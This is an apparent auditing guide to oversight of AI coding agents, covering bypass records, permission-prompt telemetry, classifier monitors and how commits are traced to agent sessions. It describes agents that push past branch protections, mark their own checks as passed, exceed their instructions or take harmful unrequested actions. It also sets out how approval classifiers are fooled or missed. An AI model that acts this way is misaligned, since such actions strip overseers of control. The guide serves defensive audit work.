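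Push rulesets can also handle exceptions one at a time through delegated bypass. A contributor asks permission to push a restricted file, and a designated reviewer approves or denies the request. A request expires after seven days. The auditor can filter the requests by contributor, reviewer and status, and check whether a reviewer approved any requests from an agent that used the reviewer's account.

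### Bypass records and the history of changes

The auditor next needs to find out how often anyone bypassed the rules. An organisation's rule insights dashboard shows which repositories had the most bypasses and can export the data. The API gives more detail on individual pushes but only covers the past month.

In one of GitHub's sample results, a user's push has the overall result `bypass`. The push passed a rule on email addresses but broke an older branch protection rule, with the explanation "Changes must be made through a pull request." It also failed a rule in the evaluate state. In another sample, a push has the result `pass` but the evaluation result `fail`. An auditor who filters only for failures and bypasses could miss that push and so not notice that a ruleset the company relies on is still only being evaluated.

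Suppose November's results for the invoice repository show 212 updates to `main`, including eight bypasses by administrators. Seven match tickets for emergency fixes. The eighth happened at 23:40 on a Thursday, and the session record shows that a terminal agent ran `git push origin main` with auto-accept on. The administrator had gone to bed and didn't know about the push. This is an exception even if the change was harmless, because the company intended the bypass for emergencies, with a person deciding when to use it.

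If the results show no bypasses, either everyone followed the rules or the results are incomplete. To check for gaps, the auditor can leave out refused attempts, sort the rest by time, and confirm that the commit identifier after each update matches the identifier before the next. A mismatch suggests that the results are missing a change to the branch. An exempt actor or a disabled ruleset could explain it, or the person exporting the results may have missed a page, since the API returns 30 results per page by default. The auditor can look up the missing commits in the repository's history and ask for the pull request behind each one.

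The website shows the ruleset's history for the past 180 days, including who made each change and when. Through the API, an administrator can retrieve an earlier version in full, and GitHub's sample reply includes the bypass list from that time. In the invented repository, the history shows that an administrator disabled "Protect main" at 18:52 on Friday 13 November and restored it at 08:10 on Monday. Exports from Thursday and Tuesday would be identical apart from `updated_at`. The auditor should examine every change to `main` during those 61 hours, because this ruleset was not protecting the branch. The audit log may also show deleted rulesets, whose own history may no longer be available.

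The vendor can also change a customer's rulesets. From 20 July 2026, enabling GitHub's Code Quality product created a ruleset that requested a Copilot review of every pull request to the default branch. After complaints, GitHub (2026) turned off these requests in existing repositories in August. The change probably did little harm, since the ruleset only requested reviews. However, the ruleset's name still includes "Copilot review", so an auditor who relied on the name would think it still requested them.

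### Attempts under the agent's identity

A direct test can show whether the rules stop the agent in practice. It should run in a test repository, because a push that unexpectedly succeeds would otherwise change the product.

GitHub lets administrators import a ruleset from a downloaded file, but that file leaves out the bypass list, so a test repository set up this way would refuse pushes that the real one allows. The auditor should have an administrator copy the ruleset through the API, including its bypass actors, and give the agent's account the same role in both repositories. Any organisation rulesets that apply to the real repository should also cover the test repository.

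The auditor then makes these attempts with the credential that the agent normally uses:

| Attempt | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Push to a new branch without rules | GitHub accepts the push | The credential can't write, so later refusals prove little |
| Push directly to `main` | GitHub refuses because changes need a pull request | The account can bypass the rules, or they aren't active |
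| Merge a pull request that has no approval | GitHub refuses because an approval is missing | As above, or the required number is zero |
| Merge with an approval only from the developer who instructed the agent | GitHub refuses | Developers can approve work that they asked an agent to do |
| Obtain an approval, push another commit, then merge | GitHub refuses until someone approves the new version | Old approvals cover code that nobody has reviewed |
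| Report the required check as passed by hand, then merge | GitHub refuses because the result came from the wrong source | An agent can mark its own tests as passed |

In the hypothetical export, the company never switched on the settings that would block the last two attempts, so even an account with no bypass could succeed at them, which would be a design failure. If the direct push succeeds, the auditor should check the bypass list and then the enforcement state.

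A failed attempt to push counts as evidence that the ruleset works only if the ruleset blocked it. If the auditor asks a terminal agent to push to `main` and the model declines, the developer should run the same command in the same terminal. Copilot's cloud agent needs particular care because its own limits may stop it before GitHub checks the ruleset. The rule results should list a push that broke an active rule as a failure, with the rule's name, and show nothing for a push the agent never sent.

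GitHub's documentation doesn't explain how an exempted push appears in rule results, which can be filtered only by `pass`, `fail` and `bypass`. The auditor can find out in the test repository by having an administrator exempt a test account, using that account to push a marked commit directly to `main`, and searching all results for the commit. If the push appears as a `pass`, exempted pushes will look like compliant ones. If it doesn't appear, the auditor has to rely on the commit chain and the repository's history. In both cases, a report of zero bypasses doesn't rule out exempted pushes.

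### Equivalent requests on GitLab and Azure DevOps

GitLab divides these controls among several settings. The auditor should start with the list of protected branches and the roles, users, groups and deploy keys allowed to push to each one. Anyone allowed to push to a protected branch can change it without a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), so the list of who may push is the nearest equivalent to GitHub's bypass list. A separate list controls who may merge.

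The auditor should also request the approval rules for merge requests. The important settings control whether authors and people who added commits can approve their own merge request, whether new commits remove existing approvals, and whether someone can change the rules for a single merge request. If the company uses approval policies that cover many projects, the auditor should ask for any exceptions to them. GitLab's audit events can show changes to these settings during the trailing period.

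On Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for hosting and building code, the rules are called branch policies. The auditor should export the policies for each important branch, including the minimum number of reviewers, whether people can approve their own changes and what happens to approvals after a new push. Two permissions let an account bypass these policies, one when pushing and one when completing pull requests. A branch can inherit these permissions from its repository or project, so the auditor should ask for the effective permissions of each agent's account and of the accounts that run the build pipeline.

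The auditor can run the attempts in the table on both platforms with small changes. The auditor should first confirm that the agent can push to an unprotected branch, then try a direct push and an unreviewed merge, and save the platform's exact response to each.

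## Approval records over a trailing period

A ruleset can require an approval, but it can't ensure that the approver reads the work. Most organisations rely on people to approve an agent's work at two points, and the auditor needs separate records for each.

Good records of permission prompts don't make up for missing records of pull request reviews, or vice versa, because the two kinds of approval catch different problems. A permission prompt covers one action during a session, and the developer who set the task usually answers it. A pull request review covers the whole finished change and should be done by someone else. Reviewers see only what the agent proposes to merge, so they may find no trace of a customer file that the agent uploaded to a public website along the way. A permission prompt could have stopped the upload, but a developer who sees commands one at a time can't easily judge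 whether the finished code is sound.

### Why one demonstration is not enough

A developer who demonstrates permission prompts to an auditor will read each one carefully. Approval records from the trailing 90 days also cover late evenings, long sessions and the week before a release, when people have less patience.

The control may also change during the period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, version 2.1.283 extended this default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. A company could therefore have moved from developer approval to classifier review during the autumn without anyone there deciding to change. A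 demonstration on 30 November would show only the later arrangement. The auditor should count decisions by week, software version and permission mode, and calculate the results separately for each arrangement.

### What to request

For every action an agent requested during the period, the auditor needs:

- the time, the session and the developer
- the full command, or the file or service that the action would affect
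- the decision, and the time the prompt appeared if there was one
- whether a person, a saved rule, an automatic classifier or a no-prompt mode made the decision
- the software version and the permission mode

Claude Code and GitHub Copilot can export records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending data from software to a monitoring system. As with session streaming, the export covers only activity after the company turned it on.

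Claude Code produces an event called `claude_code.tool_decision` when something allows or refuses an action. Anthropic's monitoring guide explains that the event includes the command only if the company sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Its `source` field identifies what made the decision, though not always precisely:

| What decided | Value of `source` | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person | `user_temporary`, `user_permanent`, `user_reject` or `user_abort` | One "yes" can cover many later actions |
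| A saved rule | `config` | Company policy and built-in safe tools produce the same value |
| The automatic classifier | `config`, with a `classifier_verdict` | Older versions record no verdict |
| A no-prompt mode | `config`, with the mode in `permission_mode` | Older versions leave the mode out |
| A hook | `hook` | The script may approve everything |

The `classifier_verdict` and `permission_mode` fields appear in Anthropic's guide to monitoring Cowork, an agent in its desktop app. The guide refers readers to the Claude Code documentation for details. The auditor should run a test session to check whether the company's version of Claude Code sends these fields. If it doesn't, the auditor can infer little from `config` except that no one made a fresh decision. A second event, `claude_code.permission_mode_changed`, helps to reconstruct the mode, but a session that starts and stays in a no-prompt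 mode may never produce it.

When a developer allows file edits for the rest of a session, only that choice counts as a human decision, and the later edits appear as `config`. In non-interactive sessions, such as pipeline jobs, later actions that match a saved rule appear as `user_permanent` even if nobody was watching, which can make it look as if a person approved each action. The auditor should therefore analyse interactive and non-interactive sessions separately.

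An auditor may also receive the wrong event. `claude_code.tool_result` has a field for the decision, but Claude Code sends this event only after an action has run, so the value is always `accept`. An export of these events will show a 100% approval rate no matter how many requests people refused.

Copilot's records are less direct. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists an event for each tool call, `copilot_chat.tool.call`, and another for accepted or rejected file edits, `copilot_chat.edit.feedback`, but none for a decision to allow a command. The edit event isn't evidence that a developer approved a command, because it records only their response to an edit. Microsoft does say that permissions are included in traces (timed records of each step) from sessions in the Copilot harness, its current software for running agents in VS Code. The auditor should have a developer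 approve one harmless command and refuse another, then look for both decisions in the traces.

### How approval records go missing

Sometimes there was no human decision to record. In June 2026, GitHub added Claude as a public preview to its Copilot plugin for JetBrains editors and warned that it ran in bypass mode, which automatically approved every file edit and tool call. GitHub promised configurable permissions in a later release. The auditor should record the installed plugin version and ask the agent to run a harmless command that would normally need approval. Even if a prompt now appears, sessions from before the plugin was updated may have had none.

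Different versions of the same product can also record different things. The AWS guide *Analyzing GitHub Copilot Usage with CloudWatch and OpenTelemetry* lists about 20 metrics from Copilot in VS Code but only five from Copilot's command-line tool. Those five cover tokens, model response times, tool calls, tool durations and agent turns, but not approval.

The records may also lack developers' names. Microsoft says Copilot can attach a developer's identity only to sessions in its older Local harness, which it will remove in February 2027. To count decisions per person, the auditor may have to match sessions to laptops by other means.

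A company's central settings may not guarantee that the export stays on. GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring* states that users can't override centrally managed telemetry settings, and its *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) says managed values always take precedence. But Microsoft's guide says environment variables can still override managed values in the Copilot Chat extension. The auditor can settle this by setting a conflicting variable on a test laptop and checking where the data goes. In Claude Code, a settings file in a repository can turn off the export of events unless a higher-priority setting, such as a managed one, overrides it.

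The auditor can look for gaps in Claude Code's events using `event.sequence`, a counter that starts at zero whenever the program starts. If the counter jumps from 41 to 58, the export or the monitoring system has probably dropped the events in between. A session that sent nothing leaves no gap, so the auditor should also compare the export with the session files on a few laptops.

### The setting that forbids no-prompt modes

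Modes that skip permission prompts, such as auto-accept or "yolo mode", are common. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in `bypassPermissions`, its version of such a mode.

GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes how administrators can forbid bypass permissions mode in Copilot's command-line tool and in VS Code. They set `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"` in a settings file in the company's `.github-private` repository, and Copilot applies the setting to people with a Copilot licence from that enterprise. The Agents page in the enterprise's AI controls shows whether the configuration is active. The file's commit history should show when anyone changed the setting during the trailing period. Claude Code has a managed setting with the same name.

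An active setting may still fail to reach a particular laptop. The auditor can test this on a machine drawn at random from the inventory:

1. Record the agent's version and the account that the developer uses. GitHub says VS Code respects the policy from version 1.122.
2. Choose a harmless command that has no saved approval, and confirm that it produces a prompt in the ordinary mode.
3. On a test machine without the policy, confirm that the same command runs without a prompt in the no-prompt mode.
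4. On the sampled machine, have the developer try to start the no-prompt mode and run the command.

The control works on that machine if the software refuses the mode or still shows the prompt. The auditor should repeat the attempt in every agent installed there, because a policy for one product doesn't control the others. Microsoft warns that the Claude agent in VS Code doesn't enforce Copilot's managed telemetry settings, even if an administrator permits the agent.

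Forbidding the mode also leaves saved rules in place. By June 2026, 5% of active Claude Code command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any Python program. Anthropic considers the two kinds essentially equivalent. Auto mode ignores these broad rules, so a developer who switches from auto mode back to manual prompts may end up with fewer checks. The auditor should read the saved rules on the sampled machine and treat any rule that allows arbitrary programs as a no-prompt mode for the commands it covers. Saved rules can also contain passwords, which is a separate problem.

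If a company wants people rather than the classifier to answer the prompts, it can turn off classifier approval separately by setting `disableAutoMode` to `"disable"` in Claude Code's managed settings. A session started with `--permission-mode auto` should then open in manual mode.

### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions never shown to a person | Actions decided without a prompt ÷ all requested actions | Harmless file reads may dominate the count |
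| Refusal rate | Refusals by people ÷ prompts that people answered | People also refuse harmless actions they don't want |
| Time to decide | Time of the answer − time the prompt appeared | The developer may have left the desk |
| Decisions per person per hour | Prompts that one person answered in each hour | An average over 90 days hides busy hours |
| Merges without an independent human reviewer | Agents' merged pull requests without approval from an uninvolved person ÷ all agents' merged pull requests | Software may count as a reviewer |

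Claude Code's tracing feature records waiting time in a step called `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`. Many companies won't have this measure for the whole period because the feature is in beta and off by default.

In an invented example, a team of 20 developers uses Claude Code from 1 September to 29 November. The export contains 40,000 requested actions:

| What decided | Allowed | Refused | Total |
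|---|---|---|---|
| Saved rules and built-in safe tools | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Automatic classifier | 13,450 | 150 | 13,600 |
| No-prompt mode | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| A person | 2,328 | 72 | 2,400 |

The company tells the auditor that its developers review what the agent does and refuse 3% of requests. The 3% is correct (72 ÷ 2,400), but 94% of the actions never went to a person for approval (37,600 ÷ 40,000). The auditor should first examine the 9,000 actions in the no-prompt mode, especially if company policy forbids that mode.

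The average developer answered fewer than two prompts per working day, but one developer answered 66 between 16:00 and 17:00 on 12 November, with a median response time of 1.4 seconds. Many of those prompts may have been for the same test command, which a person can recognise almost instantly. If they included long, unfamiliar commands, the developer can't have read them properly.

### What a 93% approval rate can and can't show

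Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 the company gave a newer figure of 97%. The increase could come from changes in the kinds of users and requests rather than from people becoming less careful.

Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many people approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they can be critical when a decision needs thought. The inference is reasonable, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because people may reject a plan when they prefer another design, whereas most approval prompts are for routine commands that deserve a "yes".

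The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a developer reviews requests carefully. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests break company policy. A careful developer who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless one catches only about one of the forbidden requests. If only two of the 1,000 requests broke policy, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% and look worse than either of them. To tell careful approval from careless approval, the auditor needs some requests whose correct answer is already known.

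### Seeding requests that people should refuse

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

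These figures come from a vendor that was arguing for automatic approval. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they worked in an artificial project where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Developers might take more care with their own company's customer data, or less care with a tool they use every day. The method is more useful to an auditor than the percentage, because a company can repeat it with its own staff.

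The auditor first agrees with management on a few actions that written policy clearly forbids, such as uploading customer data to an unapproved website. Developers agree to be tested sometime in the next few weeks, but aren't told when or what to look for. The company promises to report results only for the group and not to use them in performance reviews.

For each forbidden action, the auditor needs a harmless substitute. A program called `upload-report` could accept a web address and a file name but only write a line to a local log. A project instruction gets the agent to run it, and an "ask" rule makes Claude Code show a prompt, even in auto mode. The prompt must display enough for a reader to recognise the violation, for instance `upload-report customers.csv --to files.example.net`. The auditor tries each request in a test session first, because the agent itself might decline it.

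One seeded request per session is enough, since a second would be easier to spot. The auditor should place it early in some sessions and after dozens of ordinary prompts in others. Refusing a seeded request counts as a catch. The auditor records dismissed prompts separately and asks about them afterwards, because the developer may have closed the window by accident. Refusals of ordinary prompts also matter, because a developer who refuses everything would catch every seeded request but get no work done.

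In an invented test, ten developers receive four requests each over three weeks and refuse 12 of the 40. The catch rate *p* is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions from small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%. Even at the upper end, the developers would approve more than half of such requests. If the company had set a target of 80%, 40 requests would be more than enough to show that it missed. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly 160 requests.

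The calculation is valid only if the 40 answers are independent, but one person's answers tend to be alike. Suppose two developers refused all four of their requests, and the other eight refused only four of 32. The team's refusal rate would be 30%, but those eight would average 12.5%, and the interval would understate the uncertainty. The auditor should ask the two developers what they do differently.

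The auditor can also use the catch rate to interpret the 72 refusals in the export. If nine of the refused requests broke policy, and developers catch 30% of such requests, then about 30 reached them and they approved about 21. Because the interval for the catch rate is 18% to 45%, the number approved could be from 11 to 41. This estimate works only if the real requests were about as easy to recognise as the seeded ones, but it still gives the auditor good reason to search the 2,328 approved commands for requests that broke policy.

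### Error rates of automatic approval

When a classifier makes the decision, the auditor needs the same information about the classifier. In auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to steer the classifier to a bad decision. File reads and edits inside the project normally don't reach the classifier.

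Published miss rates vary widely because they come from different collections of actions:

| Actions tested | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, designed to fool auto mode | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

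The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. The 17% miss rate may be the most relevant to everyday work, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might accept "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

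Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier did much worse in an independent test, missing 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running and releasing software. Many of the risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing project files. Neither 17% nor 81% is a particular company's error rate, because its agents face their own mixture of clear and ambiguous requests. The auditor can rerun the seeded requests without the "ask" rule to see what the classifier blocks. The developer's message shouldn't request the forbidden action, because the classifier may treat the request as consent.

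Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode's classifier may not explain the whole difference.

In another commissioned evaluation, none of the 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through hostile text succeeded in auto mode. Even without approval prompts or a classifier, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the approval system's effectiveness.

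In the company's logs, the auditor should separate real blocks from technical failures. A `classifier_verdict` of `block` can result from the classifier objecting to the action or from a check that fails partway. A value of `no_verdict` or `unavailable` means the software refused the action because it had no usable answer. If an outage caused 100 of the 150 refusals in the invented export, the classifier objected to at most 50 actions.

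### How often people review agents' pull requests

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a non-academic set of online statistics, examined 230 agent-written pull requests merged in public repositories between 7 May and 5 June 2026. It included repositories that belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. A person other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of the pull requests.

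The rate varied from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. The median time to merge was 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex and 4.3 hours for Cursor. These differences may come from the people who use each agent. A developer working alone may have no colleague to ask for a review, but could still have read every line before merging. Amplifying doesn't count that reading as a review when the agent works through the developer's own account.

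Amplifying's figures exclude private repositories and agents that leave no public sign of their involvement, so they are a poor estimate of what happens inside a company with required reviews. But they do show that an auditor shouldn't assume a merged pull request had a human reviewer.

For the company's own figure, the auditor starts with every agent-written pull request merged in the period and removes approvals that aren't independent. In an invented export of 310 pull requests, 270 have an approval:

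- 22 have one only from an AI reviewer.
- 31 have one only from the developer who instructed the agent.
- 9 have one only for an earlier version of the code.

That leaves 208 with an independent human review, so 102 of the 310 (33%) were merged without one. The company's own dashboard might report 13%, because it counts any approval. The auditor should also check the time between the last commit and the approval, because a colleague who approves 900 changed lines within 40 seconds has met the requirement but can't have read them.

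### Fewer prompts or approval of every action

People who favour fewer prompts argue that reviewers have limited attention. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off the control. Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. On this view, a company should let routine work proceed and ask a person only before an action that is hard to undo or affects something outside the project. People might then give those requests as much attention as they seem to give plans.

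One argument for having developers approve each action is that the developer who wrote "clean up the PR" knows whether it includes rewriting history, while a classifier has to infer it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards when it replaces a person who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A classifier can also repeat the same mistake in every session across a company, whereas one inattentive developer affects fewer sessions.

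Most of this disagreement is about whether careful manual review happens. It may well happen in a half-hour session on a production database, with a dozen prompts and an engineer who understands each command. It is much less likely in a day-long session with hundreds of prompts, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that more prompts would make review worse. For ordinary development, the evidence supports a few prompts before serious actions, combined with technical limits on what the agent can reach. A company that prefers to approve every action should be able to show a good catch rate late in its longest sessions.

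## How a commit is linked to the session that produced it

An auditor has to know which session produced a commit to connect the approvals given during that session with the review of the change. Otherwise, the auditor can't find out whether the agent that wrote a carefully reviewed change was running in a no-prompt mode or had read a file containing passwords during the session.

### From task to release

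In the earlier example of the invoice export that crashed on an empty due date, an auditor would like to follow the developer's request all the way to the released product:

| From | To | Record that connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Person who started it | The ticket, and the account that gave the agent its instruction |
| Person | Session | The platform's log of who started the session |
| Session | Tool calls | The session record, with each call and its result |
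| Tool calls | Commit | The call that created the commit, or a reference to the session in the commit |
| Commit | Review | The pull request, with the version that the reviewer approved |
| Review | Merge | The code host's record of who merged which version |
| Merge | Release | The build record, with the commit that the build used |

Code hosts and build systems recorded the last three links long before coding agents existed. The link between the tool calls and the commit is new, and Git, the program that stores a project's history, doesn't require it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out that the usual supply-chain records don't identify the session behind a change either. Build provenance describes how a build system made a product, and a bill of materials lists its components. Both authors work for JFrog, which sells storage for such records, so they have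 a commercial interest in the gap they describe.

An auditor needs to know both which session produced a commit and where in that session to look, because a link to the session alone may leave a lot to search. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studies a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote in 25 sessions, with 678 instructions and 210 commits, or an average of about 27 instructions and eight commits per session. *Tracybot* (2026) compares tools that trace individual lines of code and notes that two of them, Git AI and Cursor Blame, link each line to a whole session, which may cover many unrelated tasks. A third, PromptTrace, links each line to a single prompt, but that prompt may be only "go ahead", with the actual plan in an earlier message.

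### Five kinds of link

| Link | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author and co-author fields | An agent or person had a part in the commit | Whether the names are right, and which session it was |
| Trailer with a session address | Which session record to open | Whether someone removed the address or copied it from another commit |
| Commit signature | Someone with access to the key signed exactly this content and message | Which session produced the content |
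| Session identifier in the platform's audit log | The platform recorded an action as part of a session | Anything the agent did outside the platform |
| Signed attestation outside the repository | The signer tied the commit to particular session logs | Whether the signer knew about every session |

Git fills in a commit's author field with whatever name and email address the machine supplies, and a co-author is just a line of text in the commit message. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which draws on a list of the traces that more than 50 agents leave, describes how agents put standard names and addresses in these fields. An agent's name there probably means that an agent took part, because people have little reason to add one falsely, but the auditor can conclude very little from its absence.

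The platform writes the audit log itself, so the log is more reliable than anything in the commit message. But the log usually links a session to an event, such as the creation of a pull request, so the auditor still has to trace that event to the individual commits.

### GitHub's cloud agent

GitHub's cloud agent combines several of these links. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, an announcement from March 2026 that uses the agent's earlier name, explains that Copilot is the author of each commit and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. The agent also adds a trailer called `Agent-Logs-Url`, which contains the address of the session logs. A simplified, invented commit might look like this:

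```
commit 4c1e9a7
Author: Copilot

Export invoices that have no due date

Co-authored-by: Dana Weiss
Agent-Logs-Url: (address of the session logs)
```

GitHub describes this link as permanent but doesn't state in the announcement how long the logs will last, so the auditor should open the link and save the logs.

Since April 2026 the agent has also signed its commits. Git uses a secret key to compute each signature from the whole commit, including the message and a hash that covers every file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the address in the trailer.

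According to GitHub, the "Verified" label on these commits gives confidence that the agent made them and that nobody has tampered with them. GitHub also puts that label on commits that people sign, so the auditor has to check whose signature it is. A developer could enter Copilot as the author and copy a trailer from another commit, but couldn't add the agent's signature.

The enterprise audit log provides a separate check. For an agent's actions, GitHub lists three useful fields: `actor_is_agent`, which is always true; `user`, which identifies the person who initiated the action; and `agent_session_id`, which appears only when the event comes from an agent session. GitHub doesn't explain in its descriptions of the log or the trailer whether the trailer's address contains the same session identifier, so the auditor should have a developer run one small task and compare the two.

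Suppose commit `4c1e9a7` lists Dana Weiss as co-author, but the audit log has her colleague Omar Haddad in the `user` field for the pull request. If the agent's signature is valid, nobody has edited the message since the agent wrote it. Omar may have taken over the task from Dana, and the session logs should show whether he did. It matters who started the work because Omar may also have approved the pull request.

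A commit from January 2026 predates both launches, so it will normally have neither the trailer nor the agent's signature. If a commit from October is missing one or both, somebody probably rewrote it before it reached the main branch.

### A local agent under a developer's name

A terminal agent usually uses the developer's Git settings, so its commits appear under the developer's name. Some agents add themselves as co-authors, but *Agentic Much?* notes that an option in `.claude/settings.json` stops Claude Code from leaving traces in commits. The auditor should ask for the option's value and the dates of any changes to it. The audit log won't identify the agent, because it also attributes the agent's push to the developer.

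A developer may never have read a commit that carries their signature. Developers can set Git to sign every commit automatically, so if an agent runs `git commit` on such a machine, the commit will carry the developer's signature and GitHub will label it "Verified". The signature shows only that a program on the machine could use the developer's key. A company that wants signatures to represent a person's decision could use keys that require a physical action each time, such as touching a security device.

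The only link between a commit and the session that produced it may be in a file on the developer's laptop. When an agent runs `git commit`, Git normally prints a shortened commit identifier, and the agent's software saves that output in the session record. The auditor can search the session files for the identifier. This won't work if the developer made the commit by hand or rewrote it later, or if the company has since wiped the laptop.

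Most of the commits that agents write can go unmarked. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn a long proof from quantum complexity theory into 126,367 lines of code that a computer can check. They state that language models wrote all the code and every commit. Of the project's 2,778 commits, 464 were under accounts named after agents, and another 324 were under a person's account with an agent as co-author. These 788 commits were 28.4% of the total, and the rest named no agent as author or co-author.

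The other 1,990 commits looked like ordinary human work. Lu and colleagues explain that early sessions ran in developers' terminals and used each machine's default Git credentials. They set up separate agent accounts and co-author lines later in the project.

The 28.4% figure comes from one research team that had no obligation to mark its commits, so it isn't an estimate for companies. It also depends on the team's own statement that agents wrote everything. The marks record authorship, so even the 788 marked commits may have no link to a session. But the case shows that counting marked commits can miss most of what agents wrote. An auditor who examined only marked commits in this project would also have looked mostly at its later, better organised months.

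The same team found unmarked agent replies in its code reviews. Agents using developers' credentials had written all 782 replies that people's accounts posted to review comments on particular lines of code. A reply under a colleague's name is therefore weak evidence that the colleague looked at the code. Missing marks can also weaken an automatic control. The project halted automatic repairs after five marked repair commits in a row, but any unmarked commit, including an agent's, reset the count.

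Leith gives a less certain figure from SWE-chat, a public collection of agent sessions from 205 repositories. In 117 of the repositories (57.1%), no commit counts as AI-authored, even though each has at least one recorded session. Some sessions may have produced no commits, and others may have produced commits credited only to a person.

### Matching sessions and commits by time

If a commit has no mark, an auditor can look for a session that was running at about the same time. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) tested a similar rule for linking sessions to each other. They examined 45 Copilot sessions that the first author ran in VS Code between April and October 2026. By tracking which session last changed each file and which session read it next, they found 24 pairs in which one session used a file from another.

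The timing rule linked two sessions if the second started within ten minutes of the first ending. It found seven pairs, six of which were among the 24. It missed the other 18 because the later session typically read the file long after the earlier one had changed it, with a median gap of 8.8 days.

These sessions all come from one developer, and the rule linked sessions to sessions, so 25% isn't the share of commits that an auditor could match by time. The list of 24 pairs is also imperfect because Khan and K S matched files by location without comparing their contents. Still, the long gaps are a good reason for caution, because a developer may commit code today that an agent wrote last week, not in today's session.

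Matching by time is even less reliable when sessions are long, because a commit can fall within several sessions at once. In the same study, 19 of the 45 sessions spanned more than 24 hours, and the longest spanned about 43 days. Some records may also have no usable time. In the mathematics project, the retained records covered about 30 billion tokens (the units of text that models process), and 6.49 billion of them had no date.

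A better method is to match the lines in the commit to the edits in the session records that produced them, and check that each edit succeeded. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. Leith built a tool that traces blocks of code back through Git's history to the instruction, discovery or correction that led to them. Code that had moved between files needed extra handling, so the auditor shouldn't assume that code in a new file is new.

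### How rewriting a commit breaks the link

Git computes a commit's identifier from its content, message and position in the history, so changing any of these creates a new commit with a new identifier. Developers routinely do this for good reasons, such as tidying up a branch before a merge.

| Operation | Commit identifier | Session trailer | Agent's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | Stays the same | Stays | Stays valid |
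| Squash (combining several commits into one) | New | Stays only if the final message includes it | Lost |
| Rebase (replaying commits on a newer starting point) | New for each commit | Normally stays | Lost |
| Editing the message | New | Someone can change or delete it | Lost |
| Cherry-pick (copying a commit to another branch) | New for the copy | Normally copied | Lost on the copy |

After a rebase, the trailer still leads to the right session, but nothing protects it from later editing. A cherry-pick can put the same session address on two commits, which the auditor should count as one piece of work. If the company signs the new commit, its signature covers the new version but doesn't show that the agent wrote it.

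Squashing usually loses the most information about which sessions produced the code. Suppose Dana's pull request contains three commits from the cloud agent and two from the terminal agent on her laptop. If a colleague squashes them and shortens the message to one line, the main branch gets a single commit with no trailer. But GitHub normally puts the pull request's number in that commit's title, and the pull request still lists the original five commits. An auditor can follow the three cloud commits to their session logs, but can trace the other two only to Dana's laptop.

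The session identifier stays in the audit log after a squash because it belongs to the event that created the pull request, so the auditor should record the pull request's number along with the commit identifier. The auditor should also ask which merge methods each repository allows, and squash one marked pull request in a test repository to see what remains in the final commit message.

Kainan and Hershman describe local Git history as noise and propose linking sessions only to the commit that reaches the main branch. That solves the problem of changing identifiers, but some system then has to keep a record of every session that contributed to the original commits.

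### Why an agent's summary is not a session record

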